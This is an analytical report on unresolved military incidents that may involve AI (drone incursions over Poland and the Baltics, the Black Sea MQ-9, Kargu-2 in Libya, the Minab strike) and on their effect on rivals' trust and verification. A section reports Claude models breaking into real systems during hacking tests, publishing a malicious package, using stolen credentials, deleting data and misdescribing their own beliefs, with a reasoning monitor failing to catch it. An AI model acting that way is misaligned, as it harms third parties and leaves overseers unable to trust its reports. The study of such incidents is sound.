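# Unresolved military incidents involving AI and their effect on verification and confidence-building between rivals

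## What counts as an unresolved military incident involving AI?

An AI-involved incident is a harmful or alarming military event in which software that perceives, recommends or acts may have contributed to the outcome. Examples could include a drone straying over a border or a missile crew firing on a computer's advice. The incident is unresolved if the states concerned have no shared account of whose system it was, what caused its behaviour, or whether anyone intended it. Friendly states can usually tolerate the lack of a shared account, but rivals may find it much harder because they watch each other for signs of attack and cheating.

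The words "may have contributed" are deliberately loose. Just after an event, hardly anyone outside the unit that ran the system knows what the software did, so requiring proof would exclude the cases that cause trouble. A shared account is one that the governments agree on, whether or not it is true. An incident can therefore stay unresolved even if one side's admirals know exactly what happened, and it can be resolved if the two governments settle on a convenient but false version.

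Events of roughly this kind have become common on NATO's eastern edge. Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days in 2026, according to Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). After at least four drones strayed over the Baltic states in one November night, NATO scrambled jets and three governments briefly told citizens to seek shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). Nobody has shown publicly that AI sent any of these drones off course, but the incidents show how hard it is to explain what a machine did when there is no crew to question.

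### Remote control, automation and autonomy

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, however it is steered. Under remote control, a person elsewhere steers it continuously. Under automation, it follows fixed instructions written beforehand, such as holding a compass heading or turning for home when fuel runs low. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. For example, its operators might tell it to watch a stretch of sea and let it choose its own path through the traffic. A single boat can operate in all three modes within an hour, so an investigator needs to know which mode it was in when things went wrong.

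Governments have mostly concentrated on defining autonomous weapons, which is a narrower task. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select targets itself, but a human can step in and stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that these categories depend on the operator's role and very little on the machine's sophistication, and that no agreed international definition exists.

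Diplomats are trying to write a definition of autonomous weapons. A United Nations group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally accepted wording in its *Rolling text* (2025) that covers systems able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Delegates have argued for two years over whether to include "identify" but have paid little attention to what "select" means, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*. The American definition may change too. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely conflate the existing categories.

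All of these definitions are too narrow for studying incidents. They leave out decision-support software, which recommends a target to an officer who then decides. If the officer follows a wrong recommendation, the incident involves AI even though no autonomous weapon was used. The Pentagon's directive also exempts unarmed platforms, but an unarmed boat weighing several tonnes can still sink a fishing vessel. The exemption will matter little to the government whose citizens were aboard.

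### Ownership, cause and intent

Attribution usually means working out who did something. With uncrewed systems, it helps to separate three findings: ownership (whose system it was), cause (what made it act as it did) and intent (whether anyone with authority meant it to). Investigators can establish one without establishing the others.

The drones that entered Estonia were Ukrainian, but it is unclear why they entered. Ukraine has told Estonia that it did not deliberately route them through Estonian airspace, and nothing found in the wreckage contradicts this. According to Daily Baltic, the possible causes Herem listed range from human or technical errors in setting the routes to Russian electronic or physical interference. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached the Estonian village of Krabi on 11 November by way of Lithuania and Latvia.

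Latvia had the opposite problem on 27 November, when a drone briefly crossed its eastern border. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvian forces sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying where the first drone had come from. When a drone's owner is unknown, there is nobody to ask about the other details of the incident.

The intent behind an incident can remain unclear even when the physical events are clear. *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* (Correll, 2023) reports that the American destroyer USS *Mason* shot down an attack drone heading towards it in December 2023, but officials could not tell whether the ship was the target. Sometimes the parties do not even agree on which system was involved. In September 2026, Iran circulated a video that purported to show an American Saildrone, a type of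 uncrewed surface vessel, burning near the Strait of Hormuz. A US official denied that the video showed a Saildrone, according to *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026).

Software makes it harder to infer intent from the cause of an incident. If a crewed warship turns sharply and holds its new course into another vessel, an observer can reasonably infer that somebody on the bridge chose to do it or was badly negligent. An autonomous vessel can make the same turn because its software misclassified an object, even though every component worked as built and nobody wanted the collision. Even proof of a malfunction does not fully clear the owner, who may have known about the fault and sent the vessel out anyway.

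### A ramming in disputed waters

In a hypothetical case, state A runs an uncrewed patrol vessel in waters that both A and its rival, state B, claim. Software steers the vessel along a planned route, and an operator ashore can take over. The vessel leaves its course and rams a crewed ship belonging to B. A's government says the vessel malfunctioned, but B's government suspects that someone ordered the ramming.

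Nobody disputes that A owns the vessel. B's radar track, the damage and its crew's testimony are evidence of what the vessel did. A holds the evidence that would explain why, including any forensic log, which is a record that the system makes while running and its owner keeps so that investigators can reconstruct what the system sensed, decided and did. B's radar track is consistent with at least five explanations.

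| Kind of act | What it means | What it would be in the ramming |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody meant the harmful behaviour | The software failed to recognise B's ship, or a technician loaded the wrong route |
| Unauthorised | Someone meant it but had no authority to order it | A local commander, acting alone, sent the vessel at B's ship |
| Inadvertent | Someone with authority ordered an act but did not mean its consequence | A's navy ordered a close pass to intimidate the crew, and the vessel misjudged the distance |
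| Deliberate | Someone with authority meant the harm | A's navy ordered the ramming |
| Third-party interference | An outsider changed the system's behaviour | Another state or an armed group fed the vessel false position signals |

A's announcement of a malfunction would be true in the first row and a lie in the fourth. In the other rows it would be partly true or sincerely mistaken, and A's own leaders might not know which. The inadvertent case is especially awkward because A did order a hostile act, but not the one that occurred.

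Official vocabulary does not help B much. The Department of Defense defines "failure" broadly enough to include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy cyber-attacks. That makes sense for an engineer, who must keep the weapon from hitting the wrong thing whatever the reason. But B needs to respond quite differently to a failure caused by A's programmers than to one caused by a hostile outsider, and a spokesman could honestly use the same word for both. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Puscas more usefully distinguishes unintended safety failures, which come from the limits of the technology, from malicious attacks on a system and from the mistakes people make when working with it, such as trusting its output too much.

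Third-party interference is the least familiar of the five. On 7 May 2026, two drones flew into Latvia from Russian airspace and hit an empty fuel depot at Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres inside the border. Three days later, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Ukraine had sent them and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" them from targets in Russia. The technique at issue is spoofing, which means transmitting counterfeit navigation signals so that a vehicle miscalculates its position. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia does this on purpose, though Ukraine's government has an interest in blaming Russia rather than a mistake of its own. If Sybiha is right, Ukraine intended to strike Russia and Russia intended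 to send the drones elsewhere. A finding about Ukraine's intent alone would then leave out Russia's, which is the one that mattered to Latvia.

Collisions with uncrewed vessels happen in peacetime. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an uncrewed research vessel belonging to the US ocean agency NOAA collided with a recreational boat. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the vessel had been hard to detect and that its operators had not monitored it properly. The board and NOAA are both American, but A and B have no investigator with authority over both. They would need joint fact-finding, an inquiry in which both take part or whose findings both agree in advance to receive.

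### Predictability and proof

Rivals have two broad ways of reassuring each other, confidence-building measures and verification, and the ramming makes both harder. A confidence-building measure makes a rival's behaviour easier to predict without limiting its arsenal. Examples include notification, rules of conduct and exchanges of observers. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement.

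The standard examples of confidence-building come from the Cold War. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* starts with the 1963 crisis hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between their navies. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to announce major military activities, exchange information about them and let others observe them. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added provisions for verification, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information.

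As that history suggests, the two practices overlap. Anthony (2019) notes in *Reducing Military Risk in Europe* that soldiers carry out inspections and visits to verify both arms-control treaties and confidence-building arrangements. Romansky (2025) goes further in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* and counts verification agreements as one type of confidence-building measure. The two are still worth distinguishing because they are used to answer different questions. B's fleet commander wants to know what A's vessels will do tomorrow, while B's treaty lawyers want to know whether A has kept its word and need evidence that would stand up in an argument with A.

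Suppose A and B had agreed, before the ramming, that their vessels would keep a safe distance from each other. The fleet commander valued that rule because it made A's vessels predictable. If the collision came from a rare fault that A has since repaired, the commander can still rely on the rule. If A ordered the ramming, the commander can't. If the software misreads ships of a certain shape, the commander can't rely on the rule near those ships, however sincere A may be. The lawyers face a compliance dispute, a disagreement over whether the collision was a breach. A will argue that a malfunction doesn't count as a breach, and B will argue that A promised to keep a safe distance and didn't. The answer depends partly on the rule's wording and partly on cause and intent, which B cannot see.

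Some agreements are more exposed than others. Inspectors can check a cap on missiles by counting them, and the count is the same whatever the owner intended. Rules about conduct are more vulnerable, as would be any future promise to keep a human in control of certain weapons, because the evidence of a breach would be an event that someone has to interpret. AI makes that interpretation harder. Its developers often cannot say how a system arrived at an output, and adversaries may misconstrue an erroneous one, as Romansky argues. A might open its files in good faith and still be unable to explain the turn.

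### Do unresolved incidents do the damage?

This report examines the thesis that unresolved incidents damage both confidence-building and verification. B cannot rule out that A ordered the incident, so it gives less weight to A's next notification or denial. If A is innocent, its honest explanation has been rejected, and it has less reason to offer one again.

Sceptics can answer that general political hostility does the damage and that incidents only reveal it. The Baltic drones partly support this view. Estonia does not know why the drones came, yet Herem sees no reason to doubt Ukraine's account. He reasons that thousands of drones flew against Russian targets near Estonia and only 39 entered Estonian airspace. But Estonia and Ukraine are friends, and it is hard to imagine a Baltic minister being as patient about 39 Russian drones on the same evidence. Even a friend's drones did some political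 damage. Latvia's prime minister forced out her defence minister after the Rēzekne strike, though the anger was directed more at Latvia's own defences than at Ukraine.

European experience since 2014 also tends to support the sceptics. In Anthony's account, Russia's annexation of Crimea and the war in eastern Ukraine led to the cut in military contacts with Russia, and that decision did not depend on interpreting an ambiguous event. However, he also records that European states went on to discuss military incidents in the air and at sea as a danger in their own right. They were worried about miscalculation and escalation, which are related to the erosion of agreements but distinct from it. A fair test would compare pairs of states that were about equally hostile, some of which resolved their incidents while others did not.

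Another objection is that ambiguity can help. If B could prove that A ordered the ramming, B's leaders would come under pressure to retaliate. A malfunction story, true or not, gives them a reason to hold back and lets A apologise without admitting to an attack. Anthony lists avoiding crises "in which states feel they cannot back down" among the military's tasks. That supports giving states a way out, but it does not show that an unexplained incident provides one. Uncertainty could just as well lead B to assume the worst.

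This objection and the thesis may both be right, over different periods. B's prime minister can accept the malfunction explanation to avoid a fight, and B's navy can start planning the next day as if A had given the order.

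## Which such incidents have occurred, and why are they hard to explain?

Rival militaries had accidents long before AI, and still have accidents that don't involve it. In 2022, for example, India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. There is much less public information about incidents involving AI. None of the best-documented cases has both a confirmed contribution by AI and two rival governments that still disagree about what happened. An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 comes closest. Militaries classify so much, though, that a case that meets both conditions could exist without the public knowing.

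| Case | Whose system | Cause | Intent | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 drone, Black Sea, March 2023 | American drone, Russian jet | Collision, says the US; Russia denies contact | US officials think senior Russians approved the harassment | None known |
| Kargu-2 drones, Libya, 2020 | Turkish-made, on the side of Libya's government | Nobody alleges a malfunction | Deliberate attacks | Disputed |
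| Drones over Poland, September 2025 | Russian | Orders or jamming, depending on who is asked | Disputed | None shown |
| Minab school, February 2026 | American, though without formal acknowledgement | Outdated intelligence, in press accounts | UN investigators suspect a war crime | Reported, extent unresolved |
| Break-ins during AI tests, 2026 | Anthropic's models | Partly explained | Nobody ordered attacks on real targets | Confirmed, but not military |

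### A drone lost over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, a Russian Su-27 fighter intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone flown remotely by a crew, in international airspace over the Black Sea, and the drone came down in the water. Everyone knew whose drone it was, and nobody has suggested that AI affected its behaviour. The US published video two days later, but the two governments still did not agree on what had happened.

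The encounter between a Russian Su-27 and a U.S. MQ-9 drone is hard to explain partly because the video is incomplete. In U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release* (2023), the jet passes once, releasing fuel, and the drone's propeller is undamaged afterwards. The command says the jet hit the drone on a second, closer pass, and the camera feed drops out for about 60 seconds. When the picture returns, the propeller is damaged. The views before and after are good evidence of a collision, but the feed failed when the collision reportedly happened, and the command had edited the clip for length. Russia's defence ministry denied that its aircraft had touched the drone or used weapons, according to AVweb's *U.S. MQ-9 Downed After Collision With Russian Su-27*.

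American officials believed that senior Russians had approved the harassment (NPR, 2023), but that does not mean they approved a collision. A pilot ordered to dump fuel on a drone can misjudge the distance, which would make the collision inadvertent in the sense used for the ramming.

The wreck of the uncrewed American aircraft could have helped explain the incident, but it sank in deep water, and both the United States and Russia set out to recover it. The Daily Universe reports that the aircraft's operators remotely wiped sensitive software before it went down. This was meant to keep secrets from Russia, but such a wipe can also deprive investigators of evidence. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) also points to a legal gap, arguing that the Russian jet's manoeuvres would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

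### A disputed autonomous weapon in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that detonates an explosive charge close to its target. It became famous because of one paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The panel wrote that when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated in 2020, uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and the retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

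Many readers assumed the panel had claimed more than this. The "or" leaves open which weapon made any particular attack, and the sentence about data links describes the weapons' programming without identifying an attack in which one chose its own target. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that unsupervised drones had killed anyone, and that an operator can fly the Kargu-2 manually.

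Turkey rejected the allegation. The Turkish official İsmail Demir said that his country had a clear procedure for giving the final order, which left no possibility of such an attack, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The head of STM, the state-owned manufacturer, insisted that an operator has to press a button, EurAsian Times reports. Both men had an interest in saying so, but the panel published no mission data that would settle the question.

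The panel also did not identify the unit that launched any given Kargu-2. It held Turkey responsible for transferring the drones, but described a campaign in which Libyan government forces fought with support from Turkish advisers and Turkish-operated intelligence. The attacks were clearly deliberate, but it is still unclear whether a person or a program picked the targets, and the debris of an exploded quadcopter may look much the same either way.

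### Drones over Poland

Drones crossed into Poland from the east for about seven hours, starting on the night of 9 September 2025. Polish officials first counted 19 violations of their airspace, then 21. Investigators eventually found more than 30 drones, most of them unarmed, in 27 places, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). They traced the launches to mobile platforms in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in Russian-occupied territory. The debris also suggested a Russian origin, and *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) identifies the aircraft as probably Gerberas, a Russian type that can serve as a decoy or carry explosives.

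Russia did not quite admit that the drones were its own. Its defence ministry said that it had planned no strikes on Polish territory and that the drones which had "supposedly" crossed the border could fly no more than 700 kilometres, according to European Pravda's *Moscow comments on appearance of Russian drones over Poland* (2025). It also offered consultations. The range figure is hard to reconcile with the Polish findings, because one drone came down at Mniszków in central Poland, and even the nearest edge of the Bryansk region is more than 700 kilometres away. The chief of Belarus's general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, instead blamed jamming by Russia and Ukraine, and said that his forces had shot down some of the stray drones and exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania.

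Poland and its allies differed on whether the drone incursion was deliberate. Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, said that the drones had not veered off course and that their targeting was deliberate, an assessment he attributed to the Polish and NATO air forces. Meanwhile, NATO's commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, was saying that the alliance did not yet know whether the act was intentional. President Trump suggested it might have been a mistake, and AAP reports that Polish leaders took the almost unheard-of step of contradicting him in public. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless whatever Russia had intended.

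Sikorski's main argument, as he told AP (2025), was that one or two stray drones could be a technical malfunction but 19 could not. This is persuasive if each drone had to malfunction independently, but weaker if a single cause, such as a faulty route file or a strong false signal, could have diverted a whole batch.

The technical argument that Russia sent the drones deliberately is stronger. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, told AP that a jammed drone would normally land or turn back. Military drones can also navigate without satellites, using gyroscopes and their last known position, but he argued that drones doing so could have flown so deep into Poland only if Russia had given them a mission there. False satellite signals, known as spoofing, could still have led the drones off course. On balance, the public evidence favours a deliberate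 act but does not prove one.

Polish military prosecutors closed their investigation in October 2026 because they could not identify who had ordered and directed the drone raid. Their conclusion on whether it was a test or an accident is classified. Rzeczpospolita reports that they lean towards a test, meant to probe Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. Some of the drones also carried Polish SIM cards, which looks like preparation for a flight over Poland, but the cards may have had some other purpose, because Ukrainian reporting had described modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards two months before the raid. Because the prosecutors' conclusion is secret, it cannot give Poland and Russia a shared account of what happened.

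Even the damage on the ground took time to explain, although it happened in a friendly country where investigators had full access to the site. Polish authorities first said a drone had probably hit a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. A week later, a minister said the object was probably a missile from a Polish aircraft, according to Reuters' *Polish missile likely hit house during Russian drone incursion, says minister* (2025). Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reports that prosecutors later concluded it was a Sidewinder missile from an F-35 fighter, and Rzeczpospolita says the pilot was Dutch. The public will not learn whether the pilot or the equipment was at fault.

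Nobody has shown that AI steered any of these drones.

### The school at Minab

The strongest candidate for an unresolved AI-involved incident is the strike on an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

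American officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible for the strike, according to PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), which attributes this to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. PressTV is Iranian state media and has a strong motive to publicise such an admission. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility by September.

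*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the strike to a military intelligence file that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site as a target. Both accounts can be true, because a program working as designed can still recommend a school if its file on the site is outdated. Whether that counts as a failure of the AI depends on what the program was supposed to check, and outsiders can't tell without seeing its inputs and outputs.

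The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes that a human made the final decision in the Iran school strike, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. People suspected AI well before there was evidence. Less than a month after the strike, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quoted a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

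Minab qualifies under the loose wording of the definition, because software may have contributed and the two governments have no shared account of what happened. But no public finding confirms what the software contributed. The countries were also at war, so Iran did not face the question that makes the ramming so dangerous, which is whether an attack is under way.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

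The clearest examples of AI systems doing harm that nobody had ordered are civilian. Anthropic, an American AI developer, described four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional target to retrieve hidden information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into real systems.

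Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased Anthropic research model broke into outside accounts and stopped only when it worked out that they were real.

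Suppose the security company had been a defence contractor in a rival state. Its staff would have seen a skilled intruder register accounts, publish malware and use stolen credentials over many hours, and little of this would have looked like an accident. If the rival's government had complained, the AI's owner might have denied everything in good faith. Anthropic found the first three incidents only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the fourth, from January, was not discovered until August.

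In the Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that an autonomous military system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country it attacked might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack, and its leaders might have only minutes to decide.

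Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. In September it withdrew that account, saying it had relied too much on Claude's statements about its own beliefs. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only about 1% of its actions.

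In another experiment, the researchers replayed the moment just before the model committed to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and has found no single root cause for the bias.

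The misconfiguration can't be the full explanation either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during a British government test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Why cause and intent are hard to establish

In the hypothetical ramming, suppose state A honestly wants to know why its patrol vessel hit state B's ship. Its investigators would start with the vessel, if they could get it. It may be on the seabed, like the MQ-9. If B towed it away instead, B holds the hardware while A holds the mission plans and the software's design files, and each can accuse the other of tampering. Poland and Russia were in roughly this position, with the wreckage and the orders on opposite sides of the border.

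The investigators would then check whether the vessel's navigation system had the correct position. Jamming, which cuts a drone off from satellite navigation, should leave different traces from spoofing, which feeds it a false position, but the difference depends on settings that outsiders cannot see. A jammed drone normally returns home. Ash Alexander-Cooper of the counter-drone firm Dedrone told AP that Russia now programs some drones to treat their target as home, so jamming sends them on to it. An observer who saw one fly straight on might wrongly conclude that nobody had jammed it. If a vessel was spoofed, its own log may record the false position and show it exactly on course.

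If the navigation was sound, investigators next have to establish who was in charge. If the operator ashore saw the turn and did nothing, the reason could have been approval, inattention or misplaced trust in the software. In targeting, too, a log may show that an officer approved a recommended target, but it can't show whether the officer weighed the evidence first. If Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision at Minab, investigators would still have to find out how much the recommendation influenced it.

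Some of the evidence may belong to A's suppliers rather than its navy. A company called Irregular built the test environments in which Anthropic's models went wrong, and the open internet connection was in Irregular's environment. Anthropic supplied the models and the instructions, which did not say which systems were off limits. Explaining what happened required information about both companies' parts. A navy that buys its hull, sensors and steering software from different firms would face the same problem, and each firm would have trade secrets to protect and a motive to blame the others.

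By this time A may also have changed the software, with good reason, since leaving a known fault in the rest of the fleet would be reckless. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. But testing a repaired system reveals little about the one that failed. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Investigators with access only to the newer models would have badly underestimated the problem. B also cannot tell from outside whether an update fixes a fault or destroys evidence.

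Even with the original software, A may be unable to reproduce the vessel's behaviour. Many AI models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to its plan, the model took actions outside its test environment in only about 45% of the replays. The unreleased research model stopped its attack in the real incident but continued it in most of the replays, so it may have stopped by chance.

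Rare faults are even harder to reproduce. If the vessel misreads a ship once in every 1,000 encounters, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that 100 test encounters will all go smoothly, so showing B's admirals those 100 tests would prove almost nothing. A would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The tests would also have to reproduce the conditions that mattered, which might include the glare on the water or how B's helmsman reacted. Anthropic had the easier task of imitating internet text, and it still warns that its imitations were imperfect.

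The remaining option is to ask the machine. The software that steers a patrol boat may give no reasons, but many recent language models write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call a chain of thought, and investigators can question them afterwards. However, the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Mythos 5's answers varied with the wording of the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

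A monitoring program that read the model's chain of thought would have missed the PyPI incident, because the text led the program to conclude that the environment was simulated. Researchers can also examine the activity inside the model, but one of Anthropic's main tools for this sometimes produces made-up explanations. A could therefore believe the machine's fluent explanation of the collision, repeat it to B, and be wrong.

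### Where machines make better witnesses

Anthropic could still investigate its models in ways that no one can investigate a crew. It had a numbered record of more than 1,800 actions by Mythos 5, along with the text the model produced as it worked. Researchers could go back to any point, change one piece of evidence and see whether the model acted differently. They also scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar events, a scale no board of inquiry could match.

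Human witnesses forget, and they remember things that did not happen. After an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, crew members recalled an aircraft descending towards them, while the ship's data showed it climbing. People can also refuse to talk. In the Black Sea case, the video came from the drone, and the main unanswered question was what the human pilot of the Su-27 intended.

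A detailed record is useful to a rival only if the rival can see it. Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its records and staff. The US, by contrast, released a 42-second video of the MQ-9.

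## How does an unexplained incident change what rivals believe about each other?

After the ramming, state B has to decide how far to trust state A long before anyone knows why A's patrol vessel turned. B's analysts can't observe A's intentions, but they can estimate how often a hostile state's vessels would ram a ship and how often a well-meaning state's would. They can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to update their suspicion of A.

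The numbers here are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any real pair of rivals, but they help show which assumptions matter and by how much.

### How suspicion grows

Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is hostile, meaning that A's leaders would order an attack and disguise it as an accident. B expects that a well-meaning A would have a 10% chance each year of accidentally ramming one of B's ships. A hostile A would have the same accidents but would also sometimes order a ramming, which raises the yearly chance to 30%.

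In a hypothetical group of 100 states in A's position, 20 are hostile, and six of those ram a ship during the year. The other 80 are well-meaning, and eight of them also ram a ship. B has just seen A ram a ship, so A must be one of these 14 states, six of which are hostile. B's estimate of the probability that A is hostile therefore rises from 20% to 43%.

Two of the six hostile states rammed a ship by accident, so only four of the 14 rammings were deliberate. B can conclude that this ramming was probably an accident (a 71% chance) and still consider A more than twice as likely to be hostile as it did before the incident. An incident can therefore damage trust even if most of B's officials accept that it was probably a malfunction.

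A second unexplained ramming raises B's estimate that A is hostile to 69%. B began with odds of 1 to 4 that A was hostile, and each ramming triples those odds because a hostile state is three times as likely to ram a ship as one that isn't hostile. The odds rise to 3 to 4 (43%) after the first ramming and 9 to 4 (69%) after the second. If B would leave its agreement with A once the estimate passed 50%, it would leave after the second ramming.

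That threshold assumes that B would lose as much by trusting a hostile A as it would gain by cooperating with a well-meaning one. If B would lose twice as much as it would gain, the threshold falls to 33%, and B should leave after one ramming. If B would gain three times as much as it would lose, the threshold rises to 75%, and B should stay in the agreement even after both rammings.

The jump to 69% also depends on the two rammings having separate causes, but the same software fault could easily produce both. If B believed that an unrepaired fault had raised the risk of another accident from 10% to 30%, the second ramming would take its estimate only to 56%. B might then ask why A had kept the vessels at sea.

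B's initial estimate matters even more. If B thought a friendly state only 2% likely to be hostile, the same ramming would raise that to 6%, which B could easily ignore. If B was already 90% sure of A's hostility, the estimate would rise to 96%, and B would probably have no agreement left to lose. The sceptics are therefore partly right, since unexplained incidents do little to relations that are already very good or very bad. They matter most between rivals who distrust each other but haven't given up on cooperation.

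B's estimate of the accident rate depends partly on its judgement of A's technology, which may be wrong. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes periods of hype, when people overestimate how well a new technology works, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. He is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, but the same errors would distort B's reading of a collision. If B thought A's software caused an accidental ramming only 2% of the time, a single ramming would raise its estimate of A's hostility to 73%. If B thought the figure was 40%, the estimate would rise only to 27%. If a navy boasts about its autonomous fleet, rivals may therefore be more likely to mistake its real accidents for deliberate acts.

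### What a log changes

Suppose that, after the first ramming, A produces a forensic log showing a malfunction. How much the log changes B's beliefs about A depends on how easily a hostile A could have produced the same log.

| What B learns | Probability if A is hostile | Probability if A is well-meaning | B's new estimate that A is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unexplained ramming | 30% | 10% | 43% |
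| A second unexplained ramming | 30% | 10% | 69% |
| After one ramming, a log that is hard to forge | 10% | 80% | 9% |
| After one ramming, a log that is easy to forge | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| After one ramming, no log, although B expected one | 90% | 20% | 77% |

A log's value as evidence depends heavily on how hard it is to forge. If hostile states could forge one 70% of the time, B's estimate would fall only from 43% to 40%. Even if A's log were true, B would have no good reason to believe it.

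The fall to 9% seems too large, because it leaves B more trusting than it was before A rammed its ship. Hostile states also have genuine accidents and could document them honestly. If they did so as readily as well-meaning states, and nobody could forge a log, the log would show only that this ramming was an accident, and B's estimate would return to its original 20%.

B reaches 9% only if it assumes that hostile states usually hide even their innocent accidents, perhaps because releasing a log would reveal what their sensors can do. A's openness would then be evidence that A is not hostile. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's work on trust rests on a similar idea, that a gesture reassures a rival when an untrustworthy state would lose too much by making it.

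A missing log hurts A only if B expected to see one. If no navy shares its logs, B learns little from A's failure to produce one, and B's estimate stays at about 43%. If the two sides have agreed to share logs, the same failure raises the estimate to 77%. In this example, a fifth of well-meaning states would be unable to produce a log, perhaps because the vessel sank with it, and the agreement would leave them worse off.

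### Cooperation when accidents look like cheating

Besides working out what A is like, B has to influence what A does next, which can give B a reason to punish a ramming it believes was accidental.

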